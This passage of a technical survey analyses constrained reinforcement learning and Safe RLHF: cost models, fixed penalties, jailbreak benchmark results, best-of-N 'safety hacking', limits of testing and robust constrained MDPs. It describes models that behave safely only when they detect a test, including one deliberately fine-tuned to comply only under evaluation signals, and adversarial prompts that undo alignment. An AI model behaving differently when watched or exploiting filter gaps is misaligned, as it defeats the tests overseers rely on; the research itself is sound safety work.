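*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) goes further and requires the expected cost to be within the limit with high probability. Its evaluation uses the project's own cost model to score responses to test prompts. This kind of check accounts for sampling error, the chance that a limited set of prompts makes the policy look safer than it is, but it can't detect errors in the cost model. Suppose 1,000 responses have an average measured cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is about 0.32, so the average is more than three standard errors below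 a limit of 0. If the cost model underestimates the cost of every response by 2, the true average is +1, which is above the limit, and more test prompts would only make the developer more confident that the policy meets it.

LARA calibrates its multiplier, λ, on a small set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling that set many times, calculating λ each time and using one of the higher values. This protects against an unlucky draw of prompts, but it offers little protection against a topic missing from the calibration set, because every resample is missing it too.

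### Prompts of a new kind

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models on BeaverTails and tested them on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs with that of the reference model, instead of limiting the average cost. They report that RAD was more robust than Safe RLHF on these unfamiliar requests. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses in pairs, so the result ranks the models but does not give the share of harmful responses.

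The RAD constraint alone does not explain this result. It adds up the improvements at each quantile of cost and ignores any quantile that got worse. If cost fell by 4 for 90% of responses and rose by 10 for the worst 10%, the total would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the same as if the worst responses had not changed. Giving the high quantiles more weight makes improvements there count for more, but the total still ignores any increase in cost.

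A new topic changes only the distribution of prompts. A long conversation also changes the transitions, as does tool use, because the next state then depends on a tool's output. Pandit and colleagues test single written prompts and leave multi-turn conversations and attacks through images or audio to future work. Prompts in a language missing from the human judgements would test the policy and the cost model together, since both would have to generalise from other languages.

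### The case against existing cost models

Pandit and colleagues' Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) replaces both the cost model and the adaptive multiplier of Safe RLHF. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a user asks how to trick people into revealing information from government databases. The response refuses and calls the practice dangerous and unethical, but the cost model rates the response unsafe.

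They also tested the cost models on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data. The existing model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. Their own model, trained for this comparison on Safe RLHF's training data, flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and only 22 of the safe ones, an accuracy of 97%. However, Dai and colleagues measured accuracies between 84% and 96% for their cost models. The large gap between those figures and 58% suggests that the two teams used different versions of the model, different thresholds or different scales, so the 58% is weak evidence about the cost model used to train Beaver-v3.

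If the cost model wrongly flags harmless responses, the policy would normally become too cautious rather than harmful. But if the model also flags refusals, the constraint can weaken, because refusing then does less to lower the predicted cost.

Pandit and colleagues further argue that the rankings in Safe RLHF's loss can outweigh the safety labels, because five responses to one prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels. In their example, the safest response has a cost of −0.9, and another safe response ranks as more harmful in ten comparisons. With only five safety labels to offset those comparisons, the second response's cost ends up at about +0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe because it is above zero.

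Unlike this calculation, the loss that Safe RLHF uses counts both responses' labels again for every pair. The second response then has ten labels to balance its ten comparisons, and its cost settles at −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero. In this example, the rankings move the cost towards zero but not past it.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

The CS-RLHF cost model is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Pandit and colleagues retrained its last six layers on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. There are no rankings, and the output is a probability between 0 and 1 that the response is unsafe. The policy then maximises

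J_R(π) − λ × max(0, J_C(π) − d),

where λ stays fixed, at 20 in the main experiments. The penalty applies only while the average cost of a batch is above the limit.

RePO, described earlier, takes the positive part of each response's cost before averaging. CS-RLHF averages first, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, although less than in Safe RLHF because costs cannot be negative. With a limit of 0.4, a model would incur no penalty if a third of its responses had a cost of 0.9 and the rest had a cost of 0.15, because the average would be 0.4.

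The paper lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. Because the cost is between 0 and 1, no policy could meet these thresholds as written, and the penalty would never switch off. They may be 0.4 and 0.5 with the sign reversed, since the paper elsewhere uses 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Using a fixed penalty brings back the problem of choosing its size. When Pandit and colleagues let the penalty λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to adversarial prompts stayed above the safety boundary. When they fixed λ at 30, every response was below the boundary, but many were much less helpful.

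### Prompts written to cause failure

JailbreakBench contains 200 prompts meant to get harmful responses from a model, in ten categories including fraud, privacy and malware. Pandit and colleagues trained four policies, one for each combination of cost model and objective, and collected one response per prompt. Human reviewers and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, judged the responses.

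| Cost model | Objective | Safe, by humans | Safe and helpful, by humans | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Safe RLHF failed on 86 prompts and the full CS-RLHF method on 17. Human reviewers and an outside classifier agree closely on these results, which makes them the strongest evidence in the paper. In a similar comparison on prompts from Pandit and colleagues' own dataset, 64.0% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 93.6% of CS-RLHF's.

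The benchmark was closer to CS-RLHF's training data than to Safe RLHF's. Pandit and colleagues built their dataset of about 3,680 examples around adversarial requests, and modelled 200 of its prompts on JailbreakBench. The test therefore resembles held-out data of the kind used to train the CS-RLHF cost model. CS-RLHF's advantage may come as much from training on similar attacks as from dropping the rankings.

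With Safe RLHF's cost model, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses from 57.0% to 67.5%, but this gain is also hard to interpret. The penalty was 20, while Safe RLHF began its rounds with multipliers of about 1, so the policy had a stronger incentive to avoid cost. A Lagrangian method with a lower cost limit might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

The paper's other tests are less independent. On 120 unseen adversarial prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model judged 98 of Safe RLHF's responses unsafe and 14 of CS-RLHF's, but CS-RLHF had been trained with that same cost model. People who compared responses to 1,172 prompts preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF for harmlessness 59% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred it to SACPO, the constrained method that trains for helpfulness and safety in turn, only 52% of the time.

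The 43% failure rate shows that a model can go through constrained training and still fail on nearly half of a set of adversarial prompts. It is not directly comparable to the 2.45% for Beaver-v3, because the prompts were different and Pandit and colleagues trained their own Safe RLHF policy.

### What "certifiable" covers

The name of CS-RLHF refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and

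λ ≥ R_max/ε,

then the best policy for the penalised objective has an expected cost of at most d + ε. The proof compares it with a policy that keeps the limit. Exceeding the limit by more than ε would cost the first policy more than λε, which is at least R_max, and no gain in reward could make up for that. The theorem as stated also allows rewards down to −R_max. Two policies can then differ in reward by 2R_max, so λ has to be twice as large.

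At the settings used, the permitted excess ε could be large. With rewards between 0 and 10 and λ = 20, it is 0.5, half the cost scale. Reducing it to 0.05 would require λ = 200, but helpfulness had already declined at λ = 30. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which PPO does not guarantee.

Even with a perfect optimiser, the theorem would limit only the cost model's average score over the training distribution of prompts. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. They also accept that the model may become unsafe as adversarial prompts evolve.

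They contrast the theorem with Lagrangian methods, which they say guarantee the constraint only on average over training. This is a fair description of many earlier results, but the limitation may not be inherent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds correction steps to the policy and multiplier updates, which dampen the oscillation between the two. Its convergence result applies to the final policy, which is the one a developer would deploy, but this guarantee also depends on the learned costs.

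CS-RLHF has another guarantee that applies to individual responses, including those to new prompts. The language model writes N candidates, and the software returns the one with the highest R − λ max(0, C − d). If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the measured cost of the returned response is at most d + ε. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, a human expert judged 76 of the responses returned with CS-RLHF to be safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. The guarantee still relies on the cost model to recognise harm in every candidate.

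### How selection amplifies a cost model's mistakes

The cost model misses some harm. It passed 898 of 1,000 responses from CS-RLHF, and human experts judged 56 of those, about 6%, to be unsafe. The software picks the most helpful of the passed responses, and a detailed harmful answer can look very helpful, so more than 6% of its choices could be unsafe.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call the result safety hacking: the returned response passes the learned safety filter but is unsafe. They analyse software that discards every candidate the filter rejects and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and have a higher reward than any safe response. The software returns an unsafe response whenever at least one of these is among the N candidates,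 which has a probability of

1 − 0.99^N.

This is 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

In less extreme cases, the outcome depends on which group has more responses with very high rewards. If most of the highest-reward responses are unsafe, safety hacking becomes almost certain as N grows, even if the filter's average error is tiny. A cost model's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how safe the selected responses will be.

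In Pandit and colleagues' test with ten candidates per prompt, 4 of the 80 returned responses (5%) were unsafe. That is close to the 6% expected from choosing at random and far below the 46% expected if missed responses always had the highest reward. Selecting by reward therefore did not visibly increase the share of unsafe responses at N = 10, although 80 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

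Wachi and colleagues also show how to limit amplification. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how far the final choice departs from a random one, with C = 1 for no departure. Then the probability of safety hacking differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ(1 − κ)),

for any number of candidates. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the probability is at most about 11%. Their analysis concerns selection and not Lagrangian training, but the KL penalty in Safe RLHF has a similar purpose, since it stops the policy from concentrating on a few high-scoring responses. Neither measure reduces κ. On unfamiliar prompts, where the filter is likely to miss more, even a random choice among the passed responses may often be unsafe.

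### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model that refuses every request would have no failures on JailbreakBench and could meet almost any cost limit, as long as the cost model scores refusals as safe. Only harmless prompts would show that it is useless. XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that use alarming words, for example by asking how to kill a computer process. Pandit and colleagues tested both policies on XSTest, which they had not used in training.

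| Human verdict on XSTest | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered correctly | 221 of 250 (88%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Harmful prompts refused correctly | 179 of 200 (90%) | 191 of 200 (96%) |

The two policies were much closer here than on JailbreakBench. CS-RLHF was safer without refusing more harmless requests. Safe RLHF failed to refuse about 10% of the harmful prompts, compared with 43% on JailbreakBench, which suggests that adversarial wording caused many of the failures there.

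The cost models differed far more than the policies. Safe RLHF's cost model approved only 18 of its own policy's responses to harmless prompts and 14 of the policy's refusals of harmful ones. Yet reviewers judged that the policy handled nearly nine in ten prompts correctly. Training depends mainly on how the costs of responses compare with each other, so a cost model with a badly placed zero can still improve the policy. The misplaced zero matters when the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit.

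The CS-RLHF cost model made the opposite error on its own policy's responses. It classified 241 responses to harmless prompts as acceptable, while the reviewers accepted only 225. Pandit and colleagues combine results on both kinds of prompt into one score, with harmless prompts given 70% of the weight, so a model that refuses everything would score 0.30. CS-RLHF scores 0.96 using the cost model's classifications and 0.92 using the reviewers' judgments, so a developer who relied on the cost model alone would overestimate the policy.

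### Training after the constraint

Developers often fine-tune a finished model again, for example to make it better at a particular job. This later training doesn't use the multiplier or the cost model unless the developer includes them.

The effect of the constraint can disappear quickly, as the two-response example from the previous section shows. Response A has a reward of 4 and a cost of +3, and response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. At λ = 1 and β = 1, constrained training leaves A with a probability of 5%. If the developer then trains this policy for reward alone, with the same KL penalty and the constrained policy as the new reference model, each round multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, because A's reward is higher by 2.

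| Stage | Probability of A | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| After constrained training | 5% | −1.8 |
| After one round for reward alone | 27% | −0.7 |
| After two rounds | 73% | +1.7 |

After the first round, the policy still meets a cost limit of 0, although the harmful response is more than five times as likely as before. After the second round, it exceeds the limit. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because each round's penalty is based on distance from the previous round's policy. In a real model, the size of the effect would depend on the new training data, and it might be very small if that data is unrelated to harmful requests. To keep enforcing the limit, the developer would have to include the cost in every later round and measure it again on prompts from the new use.

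## Why no guarantee covers every future situation

A better algorithm or cost model might have prevented some of the failures in the last two sections. But no method can stay within a cost limit in every situation, because the training data don't determine what happens in situations they don't include. Any guarantee has to assume something about how future situations relate to those in training.

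### Two worlds with the same training data

In a simple example, a robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a goal in cell 3. It can step left or right or wait, and it senses only its own position. In training, every episode starts in cell 1 and ends when the robot reaches the goal, so the robot never enters cell 4 or 5. In world A, cell 4 is ordinary floor. In world B, it is a hazard, and entering it incurs a cost of 1. The two worlds are otherwise identical, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per episode.

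Suppose PPO-Lagrangian trains once in each world, using the same random numbers. The first batch of episodes is the same in both worlds, so the first update is too. The updated policies then produce identical second batches, and so on until training ends. The measured cost is zero in both runs, and both produce the same policy. CPO, or any other method that learns only from these episodes, would also produce the same policy in both worlds.

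In use, the robot starts in cell 5 half the time. If its network has learned to move towards cell 3 from either side, the robot steps through cell 4. Its expected cost is 0 in world A and 0.5 in world B, five times the limit. Waiting in cell 5 would be safe in both worlds but unsafe in a third where waiting there has a cost. Whatever the policy does in cell 5, it is unsafe in some world that fits the training data.

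Training can also miss a rare situation that is in the training distribution. In the earlier example, hazard zones surround the goal in one layout out of 10,000. A training run of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of never including that layout.

Extra assumptions can rule out this construction. If the cost is smooth, changing by at most 0.2 between neighbouring cells, the zero cost measured in cell 3 means that cell 4 costs at most 0.2, so world B is impossible. The edge of a staircase breaks this assumption. With a known model, such as a correct map, the algorithm can look up the cost of cell 4 without visiting it. The designer could also assume a bounded set of environments, here only A and B, and require the policy to keep the limit in both. From cell 5, the robot could then enter cell 4 at most 20% of the time, but this guarantee would not cover the third world.

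The argument applies to any learner, including human drivers, so it does not show a flaw specific to constrained reinforcement learning. Networks often generalize correctly, as the results on new random layouts showed, but the data alone cannot guarantee that they will.

### Policies that pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) varies the policy instead of the environment. Its example is a 10 × 10 grid with a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but they are present only half the time after deployment. Three policies are safe in every test layout. The first avoids the lava with or without guardrails, the second needs the guardrails to find its way, and the third takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't.

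Santos-Grueiro proves that no test can distinguish policies that behave identically in every situation the test includes, because identical behaviour gives every possible test record the same probability. He also proves a limit on how much a policy's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the mutual information between the policy's observations and the setting, which measures how much the observations reveal about whether the policy is in a test. The share of action probability that differs between the two settings is then at most √(2I).

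If half the layouts in use have no guardrails, and tests and uses are equally common, I is about 0.22 and the bound is 0.66. The largest possible difference is 0.5, which occurs when a policy changes its behaviour completely whenever the guardrails are missing. If the observations carried no information about whether the policy was being tested or used, it would behave the same way in both settings. It could still be unsafe in use, because the same actions have different results on a wet floor that looks dry.

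Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. This was deliberate, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary training causes it.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer freezes a policy, runs 1,000 independent tests and observes no unsafe event. If each test has a probability p of an unsafe event, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when

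p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If the true rate of unsafe events were higher than 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in the tests would be less than 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be zero, but the tests are also consistent with about 3,000 unsafe events in a million uses.

| Tests without an unsafe event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Unsafe events in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
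| 100 | 3.0% | up to 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | up to 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the developer has in effect run only 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8%. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every unsafe event. If the judge misses half of them, the bound for 1,000 independent tests doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. A developer who fixes some failures and repeats the same tests learns only whether the fixes work on those tests.

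Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts came from. Suppose 1% of real prompts are adversarial but the tests contained none. If the model fails on 43% of adversarial prompts, as Pandit and colleagues' version of Safe RLHF did on JailbreakBench, these prompts alone would cause 4,300 harmful responses per million prompts.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that heavy use is only one reason a low failure rate may not be good enough. A system that copies itself could also spread a single failure to many others, so failures would not stay independent. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), we learn more about a system's safety from the few cases where it fails than from a high overall score. A test record without failures gives us no such cases to study.

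Average cost is even harder to bound than the rate of unsafe events. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states a standard tool for this, Hoeffding's inequality. If K independent episodes each have a cost between 0 and B, their average differs from the true mean by x or more with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2Kx²/B²).

In Safety Gym, B is 1,000. Estimating the average cost to within 5 with 95% confidence requires about 74,000 episodes, more than seven times as many as the Point robot had in training. The inequality requires so many because it allows for rare episodes with very high costs. Far fewer would be enough if the designer knew that costs varied little.

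### When a constraint carries over to fresh draws

These calculations assume that the developer chose the policy before running the tests. Training episodes cannot serve as tests, because the algorithm selected the policy for its performance on them. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each have a 1% chance of an unsafe event per episode, and each runs for 300 episodes. About 49 of them will have no unsafe events, by luck, and an algorithm that picks one of these will overestimate its safety.

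Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, show when a constraint that holds on a sample also holds on new examples from the same distribution. They study supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Their result depends on how flexible the family of possible models is, which they measure by its VC dimension h, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the losses are bounded and the designer has

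N ≥ K(h + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples from each distribution, where K is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model that performs best on the sample while meeting the constraints there exceeds no limit on an average by more than ε on new data. A constraint that should hold for every example fails on at most a share ε of new ones.

Learning without constraints needs a number of examples of the same order. Halving ε requires four times as many examples. For large networks, these numbers are far too high to be useful. If h were 7 billion, the number of weights in LLaMA-7B, an ε of 0.01 would require 70 trillion examples times the constant K.

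The theorem assumes that training finds the best model that satisfies the constraints on the sample, which is generally impossible for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a Lagrangian method. They assume that the losses are convex functions of the model's output, that the network can match any model in a convex family to within ν, and that some network meets the constraints with room to spare. If the losses change by at most M per unit of output, the network's limited flexibility worsens the main objective by at most

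(1 + sum of the multipliers) × Mν.

With multipliers that add up to 3, M = 1 and ν = 0.01, this is 0.04, and it does not increase constraint violation. However, the algorithm must nearly solve the training problem before each change to the multipliers. Chamon and Ribeiro note that their convergence guarantee no longer applies when the model and the multipliers change together, as they do in PPO-Lagrangian.

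Each constraint can have its own distribution, provided the designer can draw examples from it. In one experiment, a network classified 93.5% of unaltered test images correctly but failed on every image after an attack slightly changed its pixels. Chamon and Ribeiro then constrained the network's loss on attacked images, which made the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered ones. A constraint can therefore cover attacks that the designer can generate, but the theorem does not cover new kinds of attack.

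Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the policy affects which states the agent meets. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) studied agents that train on a fixed set of game levels and cannot observe the whole state. They prove that reusing levels changes the problem the agent faces, because it can recognise a level, for example by its background, and use what it remembers about the hazards ahead. If a policy is chosen before the levels are drawn at random, its average reward on them is an unbiased estimate of its reward on new levels. But the policy that is best on the training levels may do worse on others, although the difference between the training problem and the original one disappears as the number of levels grows. Their analysis concerns reward, but an agent could meet a cost limit on the training levels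 by memorising hazards in the same way.

### How much a small change in the physics can matter

None of these results applies if the transition probabilities change between training and deployment. Suppose they do, while the policy, the cost function and the starting states stay the same. Let ε now be the total variation distance, the largest share of next-state probability that moves to other states after any action in any state. Let c_max be the highest possible cost of one step.

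From any state, the discounted future cost lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ). In a single step, the change can at worst move a share ε of the probability from the cheapest next state to the most costly one. This raises the expected cost by at most γεc_max/(1−γ), and the same can happen at every later step. If Δ is the largest total change from any starting state, then

Δ ≤ γεc_max/(1−γ) + γΔ,

and therefore

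Δ ≤ γεc_max/(1−γ)².

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the bound is 99. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is almost uninformative. The factor (1−γ)² also made CPO's per-update bound very loose.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this standard result overestimates the largest possible change because it can count the same probability more than once. To see why, imagine two robots with the same policy, one under the old physics and one under the new. One can match their random draws so that, as long as they are together, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^t, and only robots that have separated can differ in cost. Adding up the steps gives

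Δ ≤ γεc_max / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γε)].

For the same values, the bound is about 50. It cannot be lower, because one pair of worlds reaches that bound. The robot always stays in a safe state in the first world, while in the second it has a 1% chance at each step of entering an unsafe state that it never leaves.

| Share of probability that moves, ε | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
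| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

These are worst cases, not predictions. If the robot slipped just as often but always recovered after one step, its discounted cost would rise by about 1 instead of 50. A change in the physics could also lower the cost.

The tighter bound can still give a useful guarantee for small changes. A policy with a discounted cost of 15 and a limit of 25 stays within the limit if ε is at most 0.0011. But a designer would have to know ε for every state, including those the robot has never visited. Even a tiny change can make ε as large as possible. If the same push always moved the robot 5.0 cm in training and always moves it 5.1 cm in use, the next-state distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1. A useful bound would then require the smoothness assumption that nearby positions have similar future costs.

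A change in the starting states has a simpler effect, because it applies only once per episode. In the earlier example with open and cramped rooms, 40% of the probability moved to rooms where the cost was 28 higher, so the expected cost rose by 11.2. The same reasoning applies to single-turn language models, where only the prompts change. If 5% of prompts are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the share of harmful responses can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

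### Hazards that the cost function leaves out

The guarantee does not cover any hazard that the cost function leaves out, such as the staircase in the earlier example, however long training lasts. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that models learned under constraints are "not necessarily safe or fair", because the outcome depends on which constraints the designer imposes.

Lowering the limit can increase the harm. Suppose the fork in the robot's path has a third route, through a doorway where people stand. This route has a reward of 9 and a measured cost of 0, but the harm it causes should have been measured as a cost of 30. As before, the short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, and the long route has a reward of 6 and no cost.

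| Cost limit | Best policy | Measured cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always the short route | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | Short route half the time, doorway half the time | 10 | 25 |
| 0 | Always the doorway | 0 | 30 |

As the limit falls, the measured cost drops to zero while the actual cost rises by half. An evaluation using the same cost function would show an improvement.

A cost model that scores a language model's responses one at a time would miss harm that arises only when responses are combined. Großmann cites a 2025 study by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe responses together revealed harmful information. The harm may also depend on facts that nobody knows during training. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless at the time, but becomes dangerous if someone later discovers a pathogen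 that relies on a closely related interaction.

### Prompts that undo training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which makes a behaviour rare, without removing it completely, leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt s multiplies the odds of P₋ against P₊ by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Text that would be typical of P₋ and unlikely under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour.

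In their theorem, each sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the logarithm of these odds on average. Behaviour is scored from −1 to +1, and P₋ has an average score of at most γ, here a negative number and not the discount factor. A prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

Suppose α is two in a billion, so that ln(1/α) is about 20, and β is 10. The log odds start at −20, reach about zero after two sentences and +10 after three. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add only 1.4, and choosing the best of 100 responses would add 0.5.

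Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained with RLHF. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, sampled sentences from it and used them as prompts for the original model. The original's behaviour worsened after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. β also seemed to be about five times larger than in the model before RLHF. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

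The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem also requires P₋ to stay badly behaved after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. If a model ignored its prompt and wrote a harmful sentence once in a billion times, no prompt could make that harm more likely. The abstract's claim that prompts can trigger any behaviour with nonzero probability therefore holds only within the paper's framework. The paper's experiment supports the framework for two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, but it used a fine-tuned copy of the model as a stand-in for P₋ because there is no natural way to extract such a component from a model.

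The theorem also does not rule out defences outside the model, such as a filter on prompts or responses. It gives a prompt length that is enough to elicit unwanted behaviour, but shorter prompts might also work, so limiting prompt length may help but does not guarantee safety. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, "alignment impossibility" theorems suggest that developers may be unable to remove specific behaviours without harming general capabilities. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not show this, because it does not cover capabilities.

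Safe RLHF nearly satisfies the theorem's starting assumption, because under its KL penalty the best policy gives a positive probability to every response the reference model could give. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies this property together with filters with limited computing power. Großmann cites a related proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

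Proving a model safe without testing it has similar limits. Großmann cites results that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For sufficiently general programs, no algorithm can decide every such question. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that particular systems may be easy to verify.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

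Despite these arguments, guarantees that hold only under certain conditions can still be useful, and engineers have always worked with them. A crane's load rating applies only up to a stated weight and with an undamaged cable. It is useful because the operator can weigh the load and inspect the cable. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions, and that many applications do not need perfect behaviour.

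A guarantee for a learned policy is useful if someone can check its conditions. A warehouse robot's operator can keep the floor dry and block off areas that were not in the training layouts. Nobody can measure ε for every state of the robot, so a guarantee that depends on it is much harder to use. A public chatbot's developer has little control over what people type. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes treating safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests, which suits guarantees whose conditions may stop holding.

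Some conditions become easier to check after release. A developer could draw 1,000 responses at random from last month's conversations and have people judge them. If none is unsafe, the upper bound of 0.3% applies to the prompts people wrote that month, including adversarial ones. It does not cover an attack that spreads the following week, so the developer would have to keep sampling and be able to restrict the model if the results get worse.

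## Methods with stronger guarantees and what they assume

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit expected cost only in the environment they train in. Methods with stronger guarantees check each action before the robot takes it, restrict later changes to the policy, test the policy on data not used in training, or require the policy to stay within the limit across a set of environments. Each guarantee depends on an assumption that the designer can state in advance, and it fails if that assumption is false.

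### A limit for every environment in a set

Robust constrained training replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with an uncertainty set U, which contains every P that the designer considers possible. The problem becomes

maximise over π [ min over P in U of J_R(π, P) ], subject to [ max over P in U of J_C(π, P) ] ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies this constraint has an expected cost of at most d in every environment in U, as long as the starting states and the cost function stay the same. Robust training accounts in advance for the possible rise in cost after training, which the shift bound in the previous section estimates.

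Suppose the short route at the fork costs 20 on a dry floor and up to 40 on a wet one. With a limit of 10, the robot may now take the short route in 25% of episodes instead of 50%, which lowers its average reward from 8 to 7. If the floor stays dry, its average cost is 5, half the limit.

The Lagrangian method loses much of its theoretical support here. With one known P, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise reward minus λ times cost as a single signal. In the robust problem, the worst physics for reward may differ from the worst physics for cost, and both may change with the policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that the usual dynamic programming method for robust problems cannot find the best policy, even for a fixed λ. According to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average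 Cost MDPs* (2025), Slater's condition no longer ensures a zero duality gap.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved with a two-state example that the duality gap can be positive. In a version with invented numbers, a robot is either at a workbench beside people or at a charger. Each step at the bench brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. At each of these steps, the robot tries to leave with probability q, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The designer knows only that p is between 0.25 and 1. The robot returns after one step at the charger, so over a long episode it spends a share 1/(1 + pq) of its time at the bench. The worst case for reward is therefore p = 1, and the worst case for cost is p = 0.25.

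| Probability of trying to leave, q | Worst-case reward per step | Worst-case cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With a limit of 0.90, the best policy has q = 0.44 and a reward of 0.69, but it doesn't maximise the Lagrangian for any multiplier λ. Below λ = 2.5, the Lagrangian is highest for never leaving, which breaks the limit. Above 2.5, it is highest for always trying to leave, which gives up more reward than necessary. At 2.5, both of these policies have a Lagrangian value of 0.75, so the duality gap is about 0.06.

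The robot could reach 0.75 by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose which of the two extreme policies to follow throughout. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the robot has to remember the result of the toss. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof that the gap is zero for a different class of policies. They also note that a Lagrangian algorithm may still find the best policy when the gap is positive.

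In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) found that training can stop at a policy far from the best, even with only two possible environments. This happens when the change that would improve the objective in one environment cancels the change that would lower the constrained cost in the other. They proposed a method that makes only one of these changes at a time, and claimed that it always finds a near-optimal policy. An erratum has since withdrawn that claim and reports that finding such a policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest.

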